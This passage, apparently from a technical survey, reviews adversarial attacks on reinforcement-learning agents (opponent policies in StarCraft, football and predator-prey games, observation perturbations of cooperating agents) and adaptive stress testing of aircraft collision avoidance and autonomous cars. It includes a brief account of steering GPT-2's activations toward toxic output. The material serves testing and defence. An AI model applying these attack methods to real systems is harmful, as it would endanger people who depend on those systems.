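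The new reward made the largest difference in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. Guo and colleagues ran the tests on a small map made for training, using targets they had trained themselves. These targets won more than 94% of games against the game's built-in opponents. The new attacker won an average of 98% of games against them, compared with 31% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. Across paired runs, the average gap was about 57 percentage points. In StarCraft II a player earns reward for collecting resources and killing enemies, so an attacker can earn a high reward without doing the target much harm.

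Guo and colleagues reproduce in their supplement a comment that this comparison is unfair. According to the comment, the original attack was meant to hurt the target, so in a game that isn't zero-sum the attacker should receive the negative of the target's reward instead of its own. When Guo and colleagues tried this in the two sumo games, the resulting attacker kept the target from winning about as well as their own method did. In StarCraft II, it didn't win or draw any games. The players start in different corners, and by the time the attacker has found the target's base, the target has an army. The attacker has to build up its own strength first, and rewarding it only for reducing the target's reward doesn't teach it to do that.

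Guo and colleagues suggest that the successful attacker may have won by playing better rather than by exploiting a flaw in its target. It also avoided defeat in 92% of games against a StarCraft agent it had never trained against, and masking its target raised the target's share of wins and draws only from 2% to 24%. Why the target lost does not matter for measuring exploitability, because the loss counts either way. But a developer looking for a specific fault to repair learns much less from an opponent that is simply stronger.

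The reward also affects how well retraining works. Guo and colleagues retrained a StarCraft target against the weaker attacker, and it avoided defeat in only 4% of games against the stronger one. After retraining against the stronger attacker, it avoided defeat in 89% of games against that attacker and 99% against the weaker one. Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues didn't train new attackers against the retrained targets, which was the test that the repaired runner had failed.

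### Looking for many failures at once

A trained attacker usually finds one way to win and repeats it. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a method for collecting different failures. MADRID searches for starting positions from which the target plays badly, without training an opponent. The paper tests it on TiZero, an agent that learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of large-scale training.

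Counting goals conceded would be a poor guide for this search. If the opponents start with the ball in front of an open goal, any team will concede. MADRID therefore looks for high regret, which is the amount by which the best possible policy would outscore the target from the same position $\theta$:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta = V_\theta(\pi^*, \pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T).$$

Here $V_\theta(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is the score of a team that follows $\pi_A$ against one that follows $\pi_B$. The policy $\pi_T$ is TiZero, which controls the opposing team in both terms. Nobody knows the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so Samvelyan and colleagues replaced it with 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three bots that come with the game. If a simple bot does better than TiZero from some position, TiZero must have made mistakes there, and the difference in score is a lower bound on its true regret.

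The search works as follows:

1. It divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and keeps a separate grid for each of the 51 reference policies.
2. It fills some cells with random positions of the ball and 20 players (the goalkeepers stay near their goals).
3. It picks a stored position and shifts the players and the ball slightly at random.
4. It plays up to 128 steps from the new position with the reference policy and then with TiZero. A goal for counts as 1, a goal against as −1 and no goal as 0. It repeats this four times and averages the difference.
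5. It stores the new position if its cell is empty or if its regret is higher than that of the position already there, and returns to step 3.

If a bot scores in three of its four attempts from some position, TiZero scores in one of four, and neither concedes a goal, the estimated regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The cells keep the search from filling its collection with similar positions from one area of the pitch where TiZero plays badly.

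MADRID found positions where TiZero failed to take advantage of being near the opponent's goal, mishandled the offside rule, or scored own goals. Weaker reference policies did better from the same positions. These results are more informative than a lost match because they show that better play was possible.

Four repetitions are few, however, for a game in which the same shot may or may not go in, so a tester should replay the stored positions before relying on their scores. The positions also come from random changes rather than real matches, so the map doesn't show how often TiZero would get into such trouble. The search may never have tried a position that is missing from the collection, so *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 text that presents MADRID again, claims too much when it argues that investigating regret across diverse situations can also ensure robustness in situations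 the model hasn't met.

### Outside the simulator

Gleave and colleagues called their experiments a proof of concept. They argue that the threat should be taken seriously in automated trading as well as in self-driving cars. A trader can't edit a competitor's market data but can place orders that appear in it. They also stress that self-play had exposed the targets to opponents throughout training, so one might have expected them to be hard to exploit. Developers can also use the method to find unexpected failures in systems that nobody is likely to attack.

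One reason for doubt is the amount of practice the attacker needs. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second (an assumed figure), 20 million steps take about 111 hours. On real hardware, the attacker would spend much of that time falling over. Practising in a simulator would be far easier, but the attacker would then need a copy of the target or something close to it. When Guo and colleagues tested their attackers on agents that the attackers had not trained against, the blocker's share of rounds without a loss fell from 89% to 60%, and the goalkeeper's from 91% to 70%. Training against a stand-in is therefore useful, but clearly worse than training against the target itself.

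The runner's network was also tiny by current standards, with two layers of 64 units. Larger and more skilful agents can't be assumed to be free of such faults, because the attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained in stages came to win around 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero. Research on new kinds of attack has continued. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the attacker's part to a neutral agent in a system with several parties, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs attacks by using language models and identifying critical states.

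Recent experiments on physical robots partly answer whether an attack learned in simulated physics still works under real friction, sensor noise and delay. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), researchers designed surface patterns in a simulator under varied lighting, then put them on real cubes and cylinders. The objects misled the policy of a real robot that relied on its camera, and were only slightly less effective than in simulation.

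*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 trials with physical robots on two surgical subtasks, using phantoms in place of patients. Adversarial attacks lowered the success rate by 61% on average, and some looked like ordinary changes, such as a shift in lighting.

Both experiments attack what the robot sees, as the first blocker did to beat the runner, so they make it more plausible that real robots have similar weaknesses. But unlike a pattern on a cube, which only has to look right, a robot opponent also has to move using real motors, keep its balance where the rules require it, and respond to a target whose body behaves slightly differently than it did in the simulator.

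## Experiments that vary what the attacker can see

Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner, which showed why the runner fell. Other researchers have instead changed what the attacker sees, to find out how much an attack depends on information. These comparisons are informative only if the attacker's possible moves and training budget stay the same. Otherwise, the attacker may score better because it gained another ability, such as altering the target's sensor readings, rather than because it saw more.

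### More information

In 2022 Casper and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each of two agents controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each, spending the first half of the steps on play against a scripted bot and the second half on play against another trained agent. They then trained four kinds of attacker against each target, also for 50 million steps. All the attackers saw the positions of the ball and the players over the last four steps and chose from the same 19 actions. They differed in what else they received at each step:

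- the control attacker received nothing else;
- the action-and-value attacker received the odds of each action the target might take, and the target's value estimate, which is its prediction of its own future reward;
- the activation attacker received the activations in the last layer of the target's network, from which the network computes both the odds and the value estimate;
- the full attacker received all of these.

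Every informed attacker outscored the control. If the extra information made no difference, the probability of such a large lead would be about 0.006 for the action-and-value attacker and 0.00002 or less for the two attackers that saw activations. Those two did as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million.

The attacker sees the target's action probabilities before choosing its own move in the same step, so it can prepare for the target's move. Casper and colleagues had penalised unpredictable play in the second half of the targets' training, so one action should often be much more likely than the rest.

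The value estimate helps the attacker learn. During training, the attacker has to predict its own future reward, because the training method judges each move by whether it led to a better result than predicted. In a nearly zero-sum game,

$$V_{\text{attacker}}(s) \approx -V_{\text{target}}(s),$$

so the attacker can start from the target's estimate with the sign reversed. This is only a starting point, since the target learned its estimate against other opponents.

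Over 50 million training steps, the target's network learned to summarize the pitch in its activations. An attacker that receives these activations doesn't have to learn to extract the same facts from a raw image.

These signals give the attacker no new information about the world, because the target's network computes them from the same view of the pitch that the attacker sees. The best achievable score is therefore the same for all four attackers. This would change if the attacker saw which action the target had actually drawn, which would help it. Yet the control was still well short of the worst case after 50 million steps, so a tester who had only that attacker would have thought the targets safer than they were.

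Faster learning adds to developers' advantage over outsiders without internal access. Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders often reach a system through an interface controlled by its developer, who can limit the number of steps. With a limit of 5 million steps, an outsider would have only a half-trained attacker, while the developer's attacker would already perform as well as the outsider's would after 50 million. The paper also argues that outside auditors may need internal access for a thorough evaluation. The football results support this for any audit with a limited number of trials.

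The same paper reports a smaller test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. The attacker altered the activations in one layer while the model read the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, and it earned a reward if a classifier rated the model's continuation as toxic. Eighteen attackers could make the same alterations, but only nine saw the layer's activations first. Those nine learned faster and were clearly ahead after 90,000 steps. By 150,000 steps the two groups were about equal, as one would expect if the information mainly speeds up the search.

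Finding failures faster didn't lead to better repairs. Casper and colleagues trained a simulated running robot while attackers disturbed its movements, then tested it with different friction and mass. Robots trained against informed attackers coped no better than those trained against uninformed ones. This was a simple control task, so the result is only weak evidence about football.

### Less information

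By contrast, SUB-PLAY, a method published by Ma and colleagues in 2024, trains a team of attackers that sees only part of the field. In their main game, the attackers play the prey, and the target is a team of two or three slower predators that try to collide with them. A second game adds food, a lead predator that sees everything, and a forest that hides whoever is inside it.

The researchers restricted the prey's view in three ways. In the "uncertainty" tests, each predator had a fixed probability of being hidden from the prey. In the distance tests, the prey couldn't see predators beyond a certain range. In the region tests, the prey couldn't see into the forest.

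Prey that can see one predator may need to behave differently from prey that can see three. SUB-PLAY therefore trains a separate policy for each case:

1. For $N$ predators, it defines $N+1$ subgames, one for each number of predators that a prey might see, from none to all of them.
2. Each prey stores its experiences by subgame. An experience consists of what the prey saw, what it did, the reward, and what it saw next.
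3. The method copies some experiences into the stores of other subgames.
4. Each subgame's policy learns from its own store, and a new version replaces the old one only if it does better in a test.
5. During the attack, each prey counts the predators in view and follows the policy for that number.

The copying is necessary because some situations are rare. In one test with three predators, the prey saw none of them 4% of the time, one 8%, two 24% and all three 65%. Let $q_k$ be the share of time in which the prey sees $k$ predators, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of these shares. If $q_k$ is no larger than a setting $\lambda$, the probability of copying an experience from subgame $j$ to subgame $k$ is

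$$\min\left\{1,\; (\lambda - q_k + \sigma)^{|j-k|/\sqrt{N+1}}\right\}.$$

Ma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. With the shares above, an experience with one visible predator has a probability of about 0.85 of also entering the store for zero visible predators, compared with about 0.6 for an experience with three. The store for a rare situation therefore receives many experiences from other situations, mostly similar ones.

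Splitting the game without sharing the data weakened the attack. With two prey, three predators and a 25% chance of each predator vanishing, the target predators caught prey from ordinary training in 78% of episodes and prey with separate policies in 83%. Sharing data lowered the catch rate to 62%, and keeping the best version of each policy lowered it to 58%. In the forest game, keeping the best versions had the largest effect, lowering the catch rate from 69% to 49%. Ordinary training wasn't tested with the same selection, so part of SUB-PLAY's advantage may come from the selection rather than from how it handles the restricted view.

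The main results use a score that combines how often the predators catch the prey with how often they collide with them.

| Limit on the prey's view | Target's score as a share of its baseline | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Predators vanish at random | 51.98% | 32.22% |
| Limited distance | 55.71% | 27.16% |
| Hidden region | 59.07% | 50.22% |

The baseline is the target's score against scripted prey that move at a constant speed in one direction until they hit something, so it is easy to beat. The gains in the last column are relative to the damage from ordinary training. If ordinary training lowered the target's score from 1.00 to 0.60, for example, a gain of 32.22% would mean SUB-PLAY lowered it to about 0.47.

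Ma and colleagues also compared SUB-PLAY with two attackers that had more access. One used the method of Guo and colleagues and saw the predators' reward at every step. The other trained against six saved versions of the predators, from early to final. SUB-PLAY had the lowest catch rate in 65 of 100 settings, compared with 11 for the attacker that saw rewards and 22 for the one with saved versions. In these games, the training method could matter more than extra access to the target.

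The prey had no memory, so those that had just lost sight of a predator acted as if they had never seen it.

### Prey that can't see the predators

SUB-PLAY still worked when the chance of vanishing was 100%, so the prey never saw a predator. In some settings, the prey also did better with a slightly restricted view than with a full one. The catch rates for two prey and three predators show both effects. "Separate" means that each agent learned on its own, and "joint" means that the agents shared information during training.

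| Chance that a predator vanishes | SUB-PLAY, separate | Ordinary, separate | SUB-PLAY, joint | Ordinary, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.9% | 48.6% | 62.7% | 91.4% |
| 25% | 40.1% | 56.6% | 57.9% | 78.3% |
| 50% | 47.7% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 50.2% | 58.9% | 59.1% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 63.8% | 66.5% |

Recordings by Ma and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for the success of blind prey. The prey tend to run to the edges of the map at top speed, in different directions, and stay there while trying to get around predators and obstacles. Running to the edge doesn't require seeing a predator, and the reward during training is enough to teach the prey that it works. This explanation is simpler than the one Ma and colleagues cite, a general argument that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour.

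Seeing more can't lower the best achievable score, so the advantage of a restricted view needs another explanation. If the restricted attacker does better by more than chance, training with the full view failed to find a better attack. The clearest case is in the last column, where predators facing prey from ordinary joint training succeeded in 91.4% of episodes when the prey had a full view and 66.5% when the prey were blind.

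Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding a little simplifies the input and makes learning easier. This is plausible for joint training, which gives the networks more input to handle. With a full view, prey trained with SUB-PLAY always see all the predators, so only one subgame occurs and there is nothing to share between subgames. Hiding some predators at random makes the other subgames occur too. This can't explain the improvement in the last column, because ordinary training has no subgames. But for ordinary prey that learned separately, hiding predators made the attack worse.

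These scores therefore can't measure the value of seeing the predators, because they also reflect how hard it is to learn from that information. In the last column, this difficulty has the larger effect.

### A flaw or a speed advantage

Ma and colleagues say that the prey use their speed. If speed explains the whole result, the predators may be unable to stop the prey, and no training would help them much. A developer would want to know whether the attack had instead found a mistake that training could correct.

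The paper's three defences provide some evidence. The first was to retrain the predators against the attack, which still worked after five rounds. This would happen if the prey were simply too fast, or if each round corrected one weakness and opened another. The second, continual fine-tuning during deployment, reduced the attack's effect only moderately, perhaps because the predators' policy changed too little.

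The third was to keep a pool of predator policies and switch between them. When the prey had trained against the whole pool, switching changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% in every setting. The prey had no memory, so they couldn't identify a policy from its earlier behaviour. They must have found behaviour that worked well against every policy in the pool.

When the prey had trained against only a third of the pool, the change in its effectiveness ranged from a 43% loss to a gain of about 10%, with an average loss of about 13% over the 30 settings. If the defender used every policy equally often, a third of the episodes were against policies the prey already knew. Its loss against the others was about 19%, so most of its effectiveness carried over to predators it had never met. Ma and colleagues recommend varied pools with regular updates as the most practical of the three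 defences. This is reasonable, but the protection they measured was modest.

The attack is thus mostly not specific to one set of weights, but it may still depend on a mistake that all predators trained the same way make. When a quarter of the predators' positions were hidden, scripted predators caught prey trained with SUB-PLAY in 31% of episodes and scripted prey in 26%, so the trained prey did slightly worse. Scripted predators catch so few prey that an attack has little room to lower the catch rate, but the result suggests that the trained prey learned something about trained predators. Speed alone also doesn't explain the attack's success, because prey from ordinary self-play follow the same rules and the target caught them in 92% of episodes in the same condition.

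A direct control would be to freeze the trained prey and train new predators against them, keeping all speeds the same. If the new predators caught many more prey, the original target had a flaw, because it was missing possible catches. If they still failed after ample training, the speed advantage would be the better explanation. A check that takes less compute is to script prey that run to the edge at full speed and play them against the original target. If they escape as often as the trained prey, the attack depends little on what the prey learned about the target during training.

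### Attackers that read or alter observations

Several papers since 2025 describe attacks on teams of cooperating agents as black-box, which is accurate in that the attacker doesn't have the target's weights. But the scale from black-box to white-box covers only access to the target's network, not whether the attacker can read or change what the target observes.

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack agents whose weights they can't see by training a copy of each agent from pairs of observations and actions. A second network is trained to distinguish the copy's actions from the real agent's, while the copy is trained to make them harder to distinguish. Because the attacker has the copies' weights, it can calculate which small change to an observation would make a copy choose a particular action.

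A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the complete state of the game at each step and selects one agent to mislead and a harmful action $\tilde{a}$ for it to take. The attacker then looks for a false observation $\tilde{o}$ that minimises

$$\|o - \tilde{o}\| + \max\left( \max_{a \neq \tilde{a}} Z(a \mid \tilde{o}) - Z(\tilde{a} \mid \tilde{o}),\; 0 \right),$$

where $o$ is the true observation and $Z$ is the score that the copy gives each action before turning the scores into odds. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls to zero once the copy prefers the harmful action. The real agent may still react differently.

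Chen and colleagues call this a "strict black-box" setting, but the attacker reads the agents' observations and actions, sees the full state and trains on the negative of the team's reward. They also describe it as able to control the selected agent's actions during training, and an ordinary opponent in the game would have none of these abilities.

In a StarCraft II battle with eight soldiers on the target's side, the new attack lowered the target's win rate from 100% to 0%, while an earlier white-box attack lowered it only to 32%. The white-box attack always misled the same agent, but the new one could pick a different agent at each step, so the gap doesn't show that having the weights is a handicap. In a battle with 27 agents on the target's side, the new attack left the target with a win rate of 28%. Random noise, which requires no knowledge of the target, left it with 23%, but the noise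 altered the observations of all 27 agents at a time instead of one, and its changes were about twice as large.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) examines whether an attacker can still do harm when it can't even collect enough data for imitation. The attacker changes each number in the agents' observations by a small amount, at most $\epsilon$, and never sees their actions or rewards. The paper's two attacks both rely on the idea that teammates need a consistent picture of the world to cooperate. For example, two soldiers who disagree about which enemy is weakest will shoot at different ones.

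The first attack, Misalign, reads the observations. It trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of its teammates, $o_{-i}$. For $n$ agents, the prediction error is

$$L(o) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| f(o_{-i}) - o_i \right\|^2.$$

The attack then searches for the permitted changes that maximize this error, so that the agents' observations become inconsistent with one another. Observations from 1,000 steps of play were enough to train a useful network, and larger datasets didn't consistently help.

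The second attack, Hadamard, needs to know only the number of agents and the size and range of their observations. Suppose two agents each see the two coordinates of an object they have to catch. The attack adds $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ to one agent's observation and $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ to the other's. These changes are perpendicular and as large as the limit allows, so they send the agents in unrelated directions. For more agents and longer observations, the attack takes its changes from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a table of 1s and −1s in which every pair of rows is perpendicular.

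Andam and colleagues ran both attacks on 22 tasks. In a food-gathering game, at least one of the attacks matched or beat an imitation attack in 6 of 10 tasks. Misalign also beat imitation at many limits in five of six StarCraft battles, and in two of them it came close to a white-box attack. Hadamard usually beat random noise in the food-gathering game and a warehouse game, but struggled to in three of the StarCraft battles. An attacker who can write to the agents' sensors can therefore sometimes break their cooperation without any knowledge of the target's policy.

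*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the attacker no such power. Its attackers are bystanders, such as other cars on a road, that take no part in the target's task. They see only part of the scene and find out how the target did after each episode. One result at the end is a poor guide to which moves helped, so the method trains a network with a memory to estimate a reward for every step. The network learns from the squared difference

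$$\left(R - \sum_t \hat{r}_t\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the final outcome and $\hat{r}_t$ is the network's estimate for step $t$, based on what the bystanders saw. With this reward, training on one StarCraft map took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million for a conventional reward.

The bystanders lowered the target's win rate from at least 95% to at most 10% on four StarCraft maps. It fell from 100% to 12% on a simulated motorway and from 72% to 28% at a junction, so the paper's claim that win rates fell to at most 10% everywhere is wrong. Crowding might explain some of the drop, since three of the eight cars in the motorway scene are attackers. Replacing the trained bystanders with the same number of random or motionless ones would show how much, as it did for the humanoid robots.

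| Attack | What the attacker observes | What it controls | What it spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | The pitch and the target's internal signals | The opposing team | 5 to 50 million steps |
| Ma and colleagues | Part of the field, or none of the predators | A faster opposing team | About 20,000 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | The agents' observations and actions, the full state and the reward | One agent's observations at a time, and possibly its actions in training | An unspecified number of observation–action pairs |
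| Andam and colleagues, Misalign | The agents' observations | Small changes to those observations | 1,000 steps or more |
| Andam and colleagues, Hadamard | Nothing | Small changes to the agents' observations | No data from the target |
| *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Part of the scene, and the outcome after each episode | Bystanders | 2 million episodes on one map |

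### Separating information from power

The football and GPT-2 experiments best isolate the effect of the attacker's information, because the attackers they compare had the same moves, training method and number of steps. The experiments measure how much the target's internal signals speed up the search.

Andam and colleagues hold the attacker's power fixed by giving every attack the same limit $\epsilon$, but their attacks differ in method as well as knowledge. The white-box attack makes each agent's preferred action less likely at every step, without planning ahead. An attacker that had the same weights and planned ahead might do far more damage, so the small gap between Misalign and the white-box attack in two battles doesn't show that the weights are nearly useless to an attacker.

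Andam and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which the attacker could disturb only some of the agents. It chose them either at random or with the Misalign network, which picks the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from their teammates'. Both attacks applied Hadamard changes, so they differed only in whether the attacker used the agents' observations to choose its victims. The informed choice lowered the team's score by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in the food-gathering game and by about 6 points in the warehouse and StarCraft, though it made the attack weaker in a few settings.

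Ma and colleagues also keep the prey's powers fixed while restricting the view, but the attackers were trained too unevenly for the scores to show the view's effect. Chen and colleagues change the attacker's powers too, since the rival attacks in their comparisons disturb the whole team, control an agent directly, or always mislead the same agent. The bystander results compare an attack with no attack, so they don't measure the effect of information.

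Comparing step counts between rows of the table is even riskier. Misalign needed 1,000 steps and the football attackers needed millions, but the attackers also had different tasks. The football attacker has to learn how to play before it can create a situation that the target handles badly, while Misalign writes false readings directly into the agents' sensors. The gap in steps therefore doesn't show that reading observations is thousands of times more useful than reading activations.

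## Stress tests of aircraft and vehicle systems in simulators

An attacker rewarded only when the target fails gets no extra reward for finding a plausible failure rather than an absurd one. This is a drawback in testing cars and aircraft, because some failure is nearly always possible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane too late for the test car to avoid it.

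Adaptive stress testing, or AST, replaces the hostile opponent with a searcher that controls the random events in a simulator, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and the movements of pedestrians. The searcher looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

### The most likely path to failure

Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, meaning everything random that happens in that step. The tester supplies a disturbance model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which gives the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) of each disturbance in state $s_t$. If $E$ is the set of failure states and $T$ the last step, the searcher has to find

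$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward that a reinforcement learner can maximise:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus of zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft during a run. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward. Rewards are not discounted, because discounting would make late disturbances count for less than early ones. The miss distance gives the searcher something to learn from before it finds a failure.

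In an invented example, a car approaches a crosswalk, and there are two paths to a collision. In one, the car's sensor misplaces a pedestrian three steps in a row, so the car brakes too late. Each error has a probability of 0.1. In the other, which has a probability of one in a million, the pedestrian turns in the first step and runs into the car. A hostile attacker gets a reward of 1 for a collision, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

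| Path | Probability | Hostile attacker's score | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensor errors | 0.001 | 0.729 | −6.9 |
| Pedestrian runs at the car | 0.000001 | 0.9 | −13.8 |

The hostile attacker chooses the running pedestrian because that collision comes sooner, while AST selects the sensor errors, which are a thousand times more likely and which the manufacturer can address.

However, the penalty for ending a run without a failure has to be large enough. For example, a run in which nothing unusual happens might have probability 0.7 and end with the car stopped 5 metres from the pedestrian. If $R_E$ is zero, this run scores −0.4 − 5 = −5.4, which is better than the collision's −6.9, so the searcher would learn to avoid collisions. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, therefore subtract a large constant $\alpha$ from the score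 of every run that ends without a failure. An $\alpha$ of 100 is more than enough in this example.

### Searching a simulator that hides its state

If the simulator reveals its full state, the searcher can use it to choose each disturbance directly, and the problem is an MDP whose transition rule includes the target's behaviour. But Lee and colleagues had to test aircraft software that was a compiled program, and they could not read its memory. An opponent in the same world would face a POMDP and would have to reason from a belief about that memory, though a tester who controls the simulator has an easier option.

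Simulators generate random-looking numbers with a formula whose outputs depend entirely on a starting number, the seed. The searcher sets the seed before each step, which fixes every random choice in that step, so the same sequence of seeds always produces the same run. It can return to any earlier situation by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. The searcher can therefore use the sequence of seeds in place of the hidden state, which it never needs to know.

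The simulator has to provide three operations:

- Initialize puts it back in the same starting state.
- Step takes a seed, advances the run by one step, and returns the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.
- IsTerminal reports whether the run has ended.

Lee and colleagues search with a tree whose branches are sequences of seeds. After $N$ visits to a situation, the searcher tries a new seed there if it has tried fewer than $kN^{a}$ so far. With their settings of $k = 0.5$ and $a = 0.85$, it will have tried about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Otherwise it reuses the seed with the highest value of

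$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward that followed the seed, $n$ is how often the searcher has used it, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely used. On reaching a situation outside the tree, the searcher adds it and finishes the run with random seeds. It also keeps a record of the best run so far, since a random finish may contain it.

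Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that only the target is a black box in this arrangement. The tester needs some access to the rest of the simulator to get the probability of each disturbance.

Controlling the seeds also gives the searcher more power than any opponent could have. If the target makes random choices using the same generator, the seeds determine those choices too. The searcher would then beat even the 50/50 door guard in every round, by picking seeds that send the guard to the other door. Those wins would not show that the guard is exploitable. The search also produces only a recording of one run from one starting position, whereas a trained attacker has a policy that can react to new situations.

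### Near collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues applied AST to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

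All the simulated aircraft carried ACAS X. The searcher controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. For encounters between two aircraft, the disturbance model came from radar records of US airspace. The pilots always obeyed, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The sensors had no noise.

The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each. With three aircraft, it found one from 25 of 100, using 1,000 iterations for each. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% doesn't measure how often the system fails, because the starting situations were likely to lead to a near collision and the searcher then steered the pilots toward one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they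 can't tell whether the other 82 situations were safe or the search missed something.

Several failures depended on the pilots' delay in responding. If two aircraft cross in altitude just after one is told to climb, but before its pilot responds, the pilot then climbs from below back toward the other aircraft. Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre suddenly or to do the opposite of the instruction before complying, which Lee and colleagues consider extremely rare in practice.

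One of the three-aircraft failures exposed a design problem. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In this failure, all three got conflicting messages, received the same instruction, and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. The rediscovery is good evidence that AST finds real faults, but it doesn't show that AST finds faults experts have missed.

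Counts of failures can be misleading. Moss and colleagues tested a program that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. The program was part of a commercial flight management system then in development. A run failed if the length of a turn differed too much from the length implied by its angle and radius. Each method got 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
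| AST | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Sampling from a database of real routes | 0 | none |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the worst runs so far. AST found its first failure only somewhat sooner than random simulation did. Most of its later failures came from refining what it had already found, and Moss and colleagues note that some may differ only slightly. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. The table therefore shows that AST concentrates on failures very effectively, but not that it found hundreds of times as many faults.

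### Failures that another system avoids

A developer who replaces an old system wants to know whether the new one fails anywhere the old one didn't. Lee and colleagues look for such cases by running two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with each system. Both systems face the same disturbances until their instructions differ. Let $G_i$ be $R_E$ if system $i$ fails and $-d_i$ if it doesn't. The searcher's total score is

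$$G_1 - G_2 + \sum_t \left( \log \rho_t^{(1)} + \log \rho_t^{(2)} \right),$$

where $\rho_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of the disturbance in simulator $i$. The score is highest when the first system fails, the second stays well clear of failure, and both runs are likely.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each. In 28 of the 27,000 paths, a near collision occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When the roles were reversed, 39 paths had a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Lee and colleagues find the 39% difference reassuring, but paths from the same starting situation aren't independent, so it is better to count situations. There were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

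The stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS comes from ordinary simulations of up to 75 million encounters, in which it cut the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the data set. The differential search is more useful for finding the weaknesses of ACAS X relative to TCAS. Alerting later than TCAS helps ACAS X avoid unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes gave an instruction as the aircraft crossed in altitude and then reversed it, so the delayed responses made the aircraft cross again.

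### Cars and pedestrians

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The car used a simple formula to keep its distance, adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead. The searcher controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The paper compared the seed-based tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which took as input the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car.

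| Scenario | Steps per run, tree search | Steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, further back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues state that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but they multiplied tree search's average over 100 runs by 100 to account for the number of runs needed for confidence. Without that factor, which the table leaves out, reinforcement learning has a much smaller advantage in two scenarios and none in the other. The comparison is still uneven because the count for tree search stops at the first collision.

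In all three scenarios, reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely than those the tree search found. The tree search had trouble setting the sensor errors to zero, and many tiny errors added up to a large penalty. Without these errors, the tree search's rewards improve to −71, −15 and −104, but they are still worse than reinforcement learning's. A single seed also determined all the disturbances in a step, so the tree search couldn't change one pedestrian's movement without changing the other's.

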